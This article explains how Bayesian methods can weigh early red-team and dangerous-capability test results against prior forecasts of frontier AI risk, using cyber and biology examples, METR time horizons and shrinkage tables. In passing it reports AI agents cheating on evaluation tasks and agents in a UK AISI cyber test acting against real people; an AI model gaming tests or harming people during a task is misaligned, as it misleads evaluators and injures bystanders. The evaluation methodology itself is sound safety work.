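# How much early red-team evidence should change a prior estimate of AI risk

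## The risk estimate before testing and what the first tests add

Before release, developers of large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Testers can usually estimate the risk beforehand, because they have seen the previous model, know the trend across earlier ones, and may have expert forecasts. The first results usually come from a few tasks over a few days, and often from a version of the model that the developer has not finished training. Someone has to decide how far those results should change that estimate, and later whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

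### Capability thresholds

Testing before release matters because harm from an untested capability can build up before anyone notices. Most large developers have therefore written down in advance what they would do about a bad result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, surveys the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

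OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical." A model that reaches High needs robust safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. In biology, High means that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

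Most thresholds are described in words, and METR notes that only xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. To compare a test score with a threshold, an evaluator must first decide which score corresponds to the description, and can get this wrong even if the test score is accurate.

OpenAI's model Astra shows the order in which evidence tends to come in. OpenAI acted on a few days of evidence more than three weeks before it reached a firm judgement. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) traces that statement to evaluations and expert assessments "over recent days", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in response. Eleven days later,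 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as "preliminary". On 1 September, after further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model meets the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

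### Why the first results are thin

Part of the reason is the number of tasks. In 2024 the US and British government testing institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that in the American tests, the new model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The two institutes described their findings as preliminary.

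A larger suite can have just as few tasks in the range that matters. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which only five take people 16 hours or longer. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

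Testers also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists three working days for Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to test Claude Opus 4.6, though an AI model compiled that list and miclchen only spot-checked it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a standard METR run alone takes at least one to two weeks, because testers must connect the model, adjust its tools on a small practice set, repair broken tasks and check the successful runs for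 cheating. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the model. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI but has since reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. It resumed most testing around the start of October, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

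The model under test is also often unfinished. Testers receive a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is based on a "near-final release checkpoint", while other testers get earlier versions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer testing window gives better measurements, but the developer may change the model in the meantime, and the measurements would then describe a version nobody will use.

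### What an early result is a result about

An early result may concern any of these quantities:

- the most a model can do, when someone brings out its best performance (its capability)
- how often it does something harmful, when asked or when it has the chance (its propensity)
- how much better people do a task with the model than without it (uplift).

Evaluators try to separate a model's capabilities from its propensities. xAI reports "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities" under separate headings, and METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) has a separate chapter on whether AI agents would attempt harmful actions. In a short test, the two are still hard to tell apart.

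SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, ran into this problem in April 2026. It had eight days to test two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total talking to them. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the later checkpoint refused almost no questions and scored 64.7%. An older model, Claude Opus 4, refused over 90% of the same questions but scored higher on the ones it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would put Opus 4 below 10%, which may understate its knowledge. Excluding them makes it look stronger than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, but the few questions it answered may not be typical of the rest.

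Refusals were also misleading in the other direction. In a set of protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint often said it could not help and then gave part of the answer. On one task, every run contained a refusal, but the runs still earned marks. Counting refusals would therefore have overstated the model's safety, and there were too few runs without refusals to measure its full ability.

Uplift is even harder to infer from these tests. The same checkpoint outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test, but that score does not measure how far a novice would get in a laboratory with the model's help. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by how much the model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, so a direct measurement needs to compare people working with the model to people working without it. SecureBio's experts thought that the model's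 tendency to give high-level answers probably limits its usefulness to novices, while experienced people might still benefit. So there may be no single figure for uplift, even for one model.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

The prior is the probability distribution an evaluator holds before seeing the new test results, and the posterior is the distribution after taking them into account. An evaluator can base a decision on the prior alone. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier Anthropic had written that it believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The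 statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go.

Usually, though, an evaluator has both a prior and some data, and Bayes' rule connects them. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being above a threshold, so the prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The evaluator sets one hard task, which models above the threshold solve 60% of the time and models below it solve 15% of the time. If the new model solves it, the likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the probability rises from 20% to 50%.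 If the model fails, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, and the probability falls to about 11%.

The rule also defines precisely what it means for evidence about one quantity to be weak evidence about another. Suppose that models trained to refuse turn down a dangerous request nine times in ten, whether or not they could have fulfilled it. Then a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 for ability and should not change the evaluator's estimate of ability, although it is still good evidence about propensity.

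A second success on a fresh task of the same kind would multiply the odds by 4 again and bring the probability to 80%. This holds only if the two results are independent given which side of the threshold the model is on. Repeating the same task can add much less evidence. METR runs every task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. For most of these tasks, the last five runs therefore added almost nothing to the first.

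### Sampling error and systematic error

Two kinds of error can make a test score differ from the quantity it is meant to estimate. One is sampling error, which arises because testers try only some of the possible tasks. If a model's true success rate is p and testers make n independent attempts, the typical size of this error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At a true rate of 30%, that is about 14 percentage points for 10 attempts, 7 points for 40 and 1.4 points for 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. The 2.5-point gap between the two models on the 40 American cyber tasks was therefore well within sampling error.

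A narrow margin of error in a report may cover only part of the uncertainty in a test score. SecureBio reports that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on a 322-question virology test, which the model took at least ten times. A different set of 322 virology questions could easily have shifted the score by two or three percentage points, so the ±0.3 can only describe how much the score varied between attempts.

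Systematic error shifts every trial in the same direction, so more trials do not remove it. The best-known cause is weak elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, in one benchmark. Repeating that test would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

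Other systematic errors can bias the results in either direction. Test tasks may be easier or harder than the real tasks they represent, and the tested checkpoint may be weaker or stronger than the released model. Cheating inflates scores, so METR's staff read through suspicious runs before publishing.

Testers can correct a systematic error by using better tools, other tasks, or a version of the model without refusal training. If they can't, the likelihood ratio should account for the error. In the hard-task example above, poor tools might mean that models above the threshold solve the task only 20% of the time and models below it 5%. A success would still multiply the odds by 4, but a failure would lower the probability only from 20% to 17%, because almost any model would fail with such tools.

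### Example: ten attempts at a set of security tasks

A developer is about to test a new model on a large set of security tasks that require finding and exploiting software flaws. The evaluators forecast from the trend and from earlier models that the new model will solve 30% of the tasks. The developer's threshold is 50%, and a model at or above it gets extra safeguards before release. The testers draw ten tasks at random, let the model try each one once, and count the successes.

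The count will be noisy. A model that solves 30% of the full set will solve five or more of the ten in about 15% of such tests, and so appear to have reached the threshold. A model that solves 50% will solve three or fewer in about 17% of tests, and so appear to match or fall below the forecast.

A sensible estimate lies between the forecast and the success rate observed in the ten attempts, at a point that depends on how many attempts the forecast is worth. Reporting the observed rate alone as the model's ability is a mistake because it discards the forecast and everything learned from earlier models. It also makes the estimate swing by ten points with each task that happens to go right or wrong.

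The opposite mistake is to explain away any result that contradicts the forecast. An evaluator can attribute a high count to easy tasks or to the model having seen them in training, and a low count to poor tools or an early checkpoint. Any of these explanations may be true, and some often are. But an evaluator who looks for them only when the result is unwelcome has in effect given every contrary result a likelihood ratio of 1, so no test could change the estimate. Evaluators can help prevent this by writing down, before the first attempt, which counts would change the forecast and which faults in the test would be serious enough to discard even a result that agreed with it.

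## Averaging a prediction with a small sample

In the example of the ten security tasks, the evaluators forecast a success rate of 30% and the developer's threshold was 50%. Bayes' rule takes a weighted average of the forecast and the observed success rate.

### The weight on the data

The evaluators do not believe that the true success rate p is exactly 30%, so their forecast has to spread probability over a range of values. A convenient way to do this is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to

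p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The numbers a and b determine where the curve is centred and how narrow it is. Suppose the model solves k of n tasks in independent attempts. The probability of this is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which adds the exponents. The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b.

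The prior works as if the evaluators had already run a test with a successes and b failures. Its mean is m = a/(a + b), and the prior sample size is n0 = a + b. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(n0 + n), which is the same as

posterior mean = [n0/(n + n0)] × m + [n/(n + n0)] × (k/n)

So the weight on the data is n/(n + n0). When the number of attempts, n, equals n0, the forecast and the data count equally. Statisticians call this calculation the beta-binomial update, and they call the pull of the observed rate toward the forecast "shrinkage". *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the calculation to tests with partial credit.

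An evaluator can base n0 on the size of a typical forecasting error. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m)/(n0 + 1). If forecasts of this kind usually miss by about 10 percentage points, the standard deviation should be 0.10, and at a mean of 30% this gives n0 = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20. If they usually miss by 20 points, the forecast should count for only about four trials. The evaluator can estimate the typical error from the record of past forecasts, which the next section covers.

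Medical regulators face the same choice when a drug company wants to reuse data from earlier trials. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers this practice. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that companies must look for all relevant outside data, including unfavourable studies, and express the prior's influence as an effective sample size. Evaluators of AI models could adopt both rules.

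### The ten security tasks, solved

Suppose the prior is Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. This prior carries as much weight as 20 trials. Ten attempts therefore get a weight of 10/30, and the estimate moves a third of the way from the prior mean to the observed rate.

| Successes in ten attempts | Mean estimate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
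| Before testing | 30% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 23% | about 0.1% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 37% | 6.8% |
| 7 | 43% | about 23% |

Seven successes raise the mean by 13 points, which still leaves it below the threshold. But the chance that the model is above the threshold rises sevenfold, which is a likelihood ratio of about 9 under the odds rule. One success lowers the mean by only 7 points but cuts that chance by a factor of 27.

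The risk moves so much because the threshold is two standard deviations above the forecast. Only the thin upper tail of the distribution lies above the threshold, and a small shift of the curve changes the size of that tail by a large factor. An evaluator who reports only that the mean is 43%, below the 50% threshold, leaves out the probability of exceeding the threshold, which matters most for a release decision. Even a result that exactly matches the forecast changes this probability, because it narrows the distribution. Three successes leave the mean at 30% but lower the probability from 3.2% to 1.2%.

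Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about thresholds in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from UK AISI. If a developer sets its threshold for concern at 25% of benchmark questions answered correctly, hardly anyone would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky. A single score gives no guidance in such close cases, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend criteria based on probabilities.

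The answer also depends heavily on n0, the weight given to the forecast. The next table varies only n0, keeping the 30% forecast and the seven successes fixed.

| Prior sample size | Weight on ten attempts | Mean after seven successes | Chance above 50%, before | Chance above 50%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 63% | 24% | 83% |
| 20 | 33% | 43% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 100 | 9% | 34% | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

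Many statisticians would not calculate anything from ten attempts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software tool for small AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. With a prior, evaluators can calculate an estimate from fewer items, but much of that estimate then comes from the prior. They should therefore show the result for several values of n0, as in the table, not only for the one they prefer.

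The n in the formula must also count independent trials. If the results of two attempts at the same task have correlation ρ, then r attempts at each task are worth r/(1 + (r − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose testers try each of the ten tasks six times and ρ is 0.8. The 60 attempts are then worth only 12 independent trials, so their weight against a prior worth 20 trials is 38%, not the 75% they would get if all 60 were counted as independent.

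Correlations this high are plausible. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent attempts would, especially for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models ten times on each task of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and on most tasks a model either always passed or always failed. METR saw much the same pattern with GPT-5.

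### The normal version and the elicitation gap

For scores other than success rates, a normal distribution is easier to work with. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation t, and let σ² be the variance of a single trial. The average of n trials then has a sampling variance of σ²/n, and its weight in the posterior mean is

t² / (t² + σ²/n)

This equals n/(n + n0) with n0 = σ²/t². In the example, σ² is about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and t is 0.10, so the forecast counts as much as 21 trials, almost the same as in the Beta version.

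In both versions the weight on the data approaches 1 as n grows, so a long enough test overwhelms any forecast. That is only right if the test has no systematic error, and dangerous-capability tests usually have one. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better-equipped user could draw out. Suppose the evaluators expect a gap of a certain size and add it to the score, but their estimate of the gap is itself uncertain, with standard deviation s. Every trial shares the same gap, so more trials do not reduce s. The corrected score has a variance of s² + σ²/n, and its weight is

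t² / (t² + s² + σ²/n)

However many trials the testers run, this weight never exceeds t²/(t² + s²).

If t and s are both 10 points, the limit on the weight is one half. Ten attempts get a weight of 24%, a hundred get 45% and a thousand get 49.5%. However many attempts it includes, a test with this much uncertainty about the gap is worth no more than σ²/s² = 21 independent attempts without that uncertainty.

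Suppose a model solves 40% of 1,000 tasks and the evaluators expect a gap of 10 points, so the corrected score is 50%. Their estimate moves halfway from 30% to 50%, to 40%, with a standard deviation of 7 points and about an 8% chance that the true capability is above the threshold. Evaluators who treated the correction as exact would put the estimate just under 50% and the chance at nearly 40%.

Allowing for the gap raises the estimated risk after a low score. In the normal version, if the evaluators see one success in ten and assume no gap, the chance that the model is above the threshold is below 0.1%. If they expect a gap of 10 points, give or take 10, the chance is about 0.5%.

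To raise the limit, evaluators have to learn more about the gap. If they halve s by trying better tools on a few tasks and recording how much the score improves, the limit rises from 50% to 80%. Forty attempts would then get a weight of 56%, which is more weight than a thousand attempts got before. When testing time is short, comparing tools can therefore be more useful than adding attempts.

The normal version treats the gap as equally likely to be larger or smaller than expected, but weak elicitation lowers scores and hardly ever raises them. A high score is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than the formula implies, and a low score is somewhat weaker evidence. A later section covers the extreme case, a test that finds nothing.

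The same limit applies to any other error that all trials share, such as test tasks that differ from real attacks. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Neither figure measures accuracy on other kinds of questions, so an evaluator who wants to predict real attacks still needs an allowance like s.

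### Learning the amount of shrinkage from related tasks

So far the evaluators have chosen n0 by judgement. If they have results from several related groups of tasks, or from several models, they can estimate it with a hierarchical model. In this model, each group or model has its own true success rate, and these rates come from one common distribution. The evaluators estimate the centre and width of that distribution together with the rates.

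Suppose testers have results for many families of security tasks, with ten attempts in each family and an average success rate of 30%. Sampling error alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 14 points. If their standard deviation is 17 points, most of the variation is noise. The estimated standard deviation of the true rates is then only about 9 points, and each family's own result gets a weight of about 30%. A family with six successes in ten has an estimated success rate of 39%. If the observed standard deviation is instead 25 points, the true rates must differ much more, so the weight rises to about 74% and the estimate for the same family rises to 52%.

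HiBayES applies this idea at several levels, grouping attempts by question, questions by topic, and topics by domain. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% of 1,257 coding questions. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning, whereas HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains. The estimates for each domain hardly moved, since thousands of answers outweigh almost any prior.

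The GAIA demonstration, with ten attempts per task, was closer to an early test. The model fitted the data better when it gave each task its own success rate. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up by the HiBayES developers, compared the approach with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. Shrinkage tends to produce this stability whether or not the estimates are accurate.

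Hierarchical models can also help predict whether persistent attackers will succeed, since such attackers can try a task far more often than a tester can. If an AI model fails a task in all ten attempts, a calculation based only on its observed success rate of zero predicts that it would also fail in all of 60 attempts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) instead estimated how success rates vary across all the tasks in a benchmark. They then predicted the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60. With ten observed attempts per task, this reduced the mean error from 5.1 to 2.9 percentage points. Direct counting was more accurate when testers had already made as many attempts as they wanted to predict.

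Results from earlier models can also be used to estimate how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the results to work out where a new model ranked among the six. With 20 questions they could still assign each new model to one position with at least 65% confidence, but with ten or fewer their confidence in the most likely position fell below 50%. If a new model is stronger than all six, as a new frontier model may be, the method can show little more than that it ranks above the best of them.

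A strong prior can also decide the answer on its own. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated two models on three tasks, one with only 200 questions. A standard method could not tell which model was better, but a hierarchical model with a prior worth about 4,000 trials could. However, that prior already had a mean of 52.5% for the better model and 50% for the other, and the 200 questions had a weight of under 5%. The prior steadied the estimate from the small sample, but it also supplied most of the correct answer, because the estimated difference would have almost vanished if both models had had the same prior mean.

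Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the posterior for each model as a prior for later evaluations, and learning how well automated scores predict red-teaming results. The UK AI Security Institute adds in its *HiBayES* announcement that the framework could help predict the results of human uplift studies. These are plans so far, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial described in a later section, pooled its five laboratory tasks with a hierarchical model.

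### A prior worth two trials

In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (November 2026), Ergun, Wang and colleagues tested how much weight old results deserve. They entered a competition to predict how AI systems would do on new benchmarks. Their program was given between 0 and 31 of a system's results on a benchmark and then predicted its other results there. The prior mean came from 17.7 million public results, but the prior counted only as much as two new results. With n new results, the weight on the new data was therefore n/(n + 2), so after 31 results the prior kept about 6% of the weight.

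The competition used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The program averaged 0.188 across the different amounts of data, which is 24.6% lower.

To see how much the prior mattered, the researchers replayed public results for 79 system-benchmark pairs using priors of different strengths.

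| Prior sample size | Average Brier score | Brier score after 31 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.174 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 8 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |

A prior worth 32 trials did worst, and still lagged after 31 results. The millions of old results also added nothing to the forecast itself. Replacing the fitted prior mean with a flat 50% gave an average score of 0.1996, marginally better than the fitted version's 0.2003. Almost all of the gain came from the new results.

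Not every forecast is worth two trials. For 46 of the 79 combinations, the program had too little history on the particular model and used a general average over all models. A prior worth two trials with a mean of 50% has a standard deviation of 29 points, which fairly reflects how little a general average reveals about one system on one benchmark. A forecast that usually comes within 10 points deserves about ten times as much weight. The researchers had also tuned their method on these 79 combinations, and the competition score comes from a single run.

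Results on ordinary benchmarks may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. The competition involved predicting more results from the same test with the same tools, so there was no elicitation gap and no limit on how much weight the data could get. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-equipped attacker could do faces both. The Brier score also averages over all predictions, so a method can score well and still miss a rare jump past a threshold.

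Another problem is that the new model is often stronger than any model in the historical data. Tironi and colleagues cite research by Zhang and others on methods that use older models' results to predict a full benchmark score from a few items. For stronger models, those methods rarely beat the plain average of a random sample.

Ordinary benchmark scores are even less informative about propensities. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), models with similar scores on general-knowledge and science benchmarks can have quite different safety scores. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for tests of misaligned behaviour and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An evaluator who learns that a new model is better at science questions therefore learns little about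 how often it would comply with a harmful request.

### When the forecast and the data clash

Averaging works well when the forecast and the data roughly agree, but when they are far apart it can produce an estimate that neither supports. Suppose a normal prior is centred on 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a test gives 80% with a standard error of 10 points. The posterior is centred on 55%, which is two and a half standard deviations from both. Its standard deviation is 7 points, the same as if the test had also given 30%. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) describes this failure, which statisticians call a conflict of information.

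Evaluators can work out in advance which results would conflict with the prior. Under the Beta(6, 14) prior, the probability of seven or more successes in ten attempts is 3%, and the probability of nine or more is about 1 in 650. If the model solves nine tasks, the more likely explanation is that the forecast was wrong in some way that the prior did not allow for.

The usual remedy is a prior with heavy tails, which gives more probability to values far from its centre. A mixture of distributions is an easy way to build one. In the table below, the evaluators give 90% of the probability to Beta(6, 14). They give the other 10% to the possibility that their forecasting method has failed for this model, in which case they consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

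| Successes in ten attempts | Beta(6, 14): mean | Beta(6, 14): chance above 50% | Mixture: mean | Mixture: chance above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30% | 3.2% | 32% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.2% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 43% | 23% | 51% | 44% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 79% | 93% |

Nine successes are about 65 times as probable if the forecasting method has failed as they are under Beta(6, 14). That raises the probability of a failed forecast from 10% to 88%, so the estimate then depends mostly on the data. After three successes, the two priors give almost the same mean. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) requires a heavy-tailed prior to behave like the ordinary one when the prior and the data don't conflict.

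The 10% is a judgement, and it affects the estimate. If it were 1%, nine successes would give a mean of 63%. Evaluators should base that judgement on how often their past forecasts have failed badly, and make it before they see the results.

Heavy tails can also favour the forecast. If the evaluators assume that test results are occasionally far off and that the forecast is not, the same mathematics leads them to discard a surprising result. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of research on such conflicts, including proofs that, under certain assumptions, one source loses all influence as the conflict grows. But O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs do not cover models as complex as those in everyday use. The draft FDA guidance, as Hogan Lovells describes it, lists mixture and hierarchical priors among the ways to protect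 a trial from a prior that conflicts with the data.

Testers should trust a surprisingly high score more than a surprisingly low one. A model seldom solves nine hard security tasks by luck, so a high score should override the forecast once testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers. A low score can easily result from poor tools or refusals, so testers should check for these before abandoning the forecast.

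### Whether shrinkage hides a real jump

Averaging the forecast with the test results could hide a real jump in capability. Forecasts are based on earlier models, so they are least reliable when a new model breaks with the trend, which is also when test results matter most. In the example, a model that solved seven of ten tasks gets an estimate of 43%. A developer who compares that estimate with the 50% threshold might release a dangerous model that they would have held back based on the raw score of 70%. Hierarchical models can also hide a jump if an AI model has improved sharply at only one kind of attack, because pooling pulls its estimated score on that attack toward its weaker results.

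Much of this objection is about reporting only the mean. The calculation that gives 43% also gives a 23% chance that the model is above the threshold, up from 3.2%, and few developers would ignore that change. Running more trials is the sensible response, and if the jump is real, the estimate will quickly move away from the prior. If the model ends up solving 28 of 40 tasks, still 70%, the mean rises to 57% and the chance of being above the threshold rises to 85%.

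Relying on raw scores leads to mistakes too. If forecasts are as accurate as the Beta(6, 14) prior assumes, about three in four models that solve seven of ten tasks are still below the threshold, so a developer that acted on every such score would mostly be responding to luck. The problem is worse when someone picks the highest or lowest of several scores (see the section on checkpoints). Shrinkage also guards against false reassurance. After one success in ten, the raw score is 10%, but the estimate falls only to 23%.

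The objection is valid when the prior is too narrow. Beta(6, 14) puts the chance that the model is above the threshold at only 3.2%. If one new model in ten breaks with the trend, that is too low, and the error carries into every later calculation. The mixture prior corrects for this and puts the chance after seven successes at 44%. With hierarchical models, evaluators can reduce the problem by pooling only tasks that require similar skills and by publishing each group's raw count next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see when a group differs from the rest.

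## How accurate predictions made before testing have been

In the security example, the forecast has a weight of 20 trials, which assumes that such forecasts usually miss by about 10 percentage points. Evaluators can check such assumptions against past forecasts with known outcomes. The record for AI is short, and most of it comes from a period when models improved faster than forecasters expected. Some forecasts were still too high, and the errors vary a lot between forecasting methods.

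### Trend lines: METR's time horizons

To make a trend forecast, forecasters fit a line to past models' scores by release date and extend it to predict the score at a future date. They usually use a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line.

The best-known series is the time horizons that METR estimates from each model's results on tasks of different lengths. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. November 2026 was 20 months later, so the trend gave

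1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings. Horizons had to double every 4.2 months to grow from one hour to 27 in 20 months.

Part of that gap could come from the new tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its earlier suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimates shifted a lot, even for models that had not changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

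The new tasks cannot explain the whole error, because most of it had already appeared in results from the January suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about one hour when measured in March 2025, scored 60 minutes on that suite too. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on it in February 2026, when the seven-month doubling trend predicted three hours. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, when the trend predicted four hours. The confidence intervals for both models were very wide, but even their lower ends, 5.3 and 8.5 hours, were above the trend.

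Nobody can check the 27-hour figure on the January suite, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours on it unreliable. The figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

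Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An evaluator who sets a threshold at, say, 40 hours needs an accurate horizon as well as an accurate growth rate.

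*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted through the 2-to-30-minute range could have overestimated later growth, which makes the later underestimate more surprising.

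### Which past models to include in a trend

A forecaster also has to decide how far back the trend should go. In January 2026, for example, a forecaster could have started from METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and used METR's doubling times to predict the longest time horizon of any model in November 2026.

| Models used for the trend | Forecast from the old tasks | Forecast from the January 2026 tasks |
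|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 18 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 22 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 49 hours | 93 hours |

METR later reported 27 hours, which is in the lower part of this range. The forecast from the longest record was about a third too low, and the one from the shortest was more than three times too high. The choice of starting year therefore mattered more than the noise in any one model's score, and a prior should be wide enough to reflect that choice.

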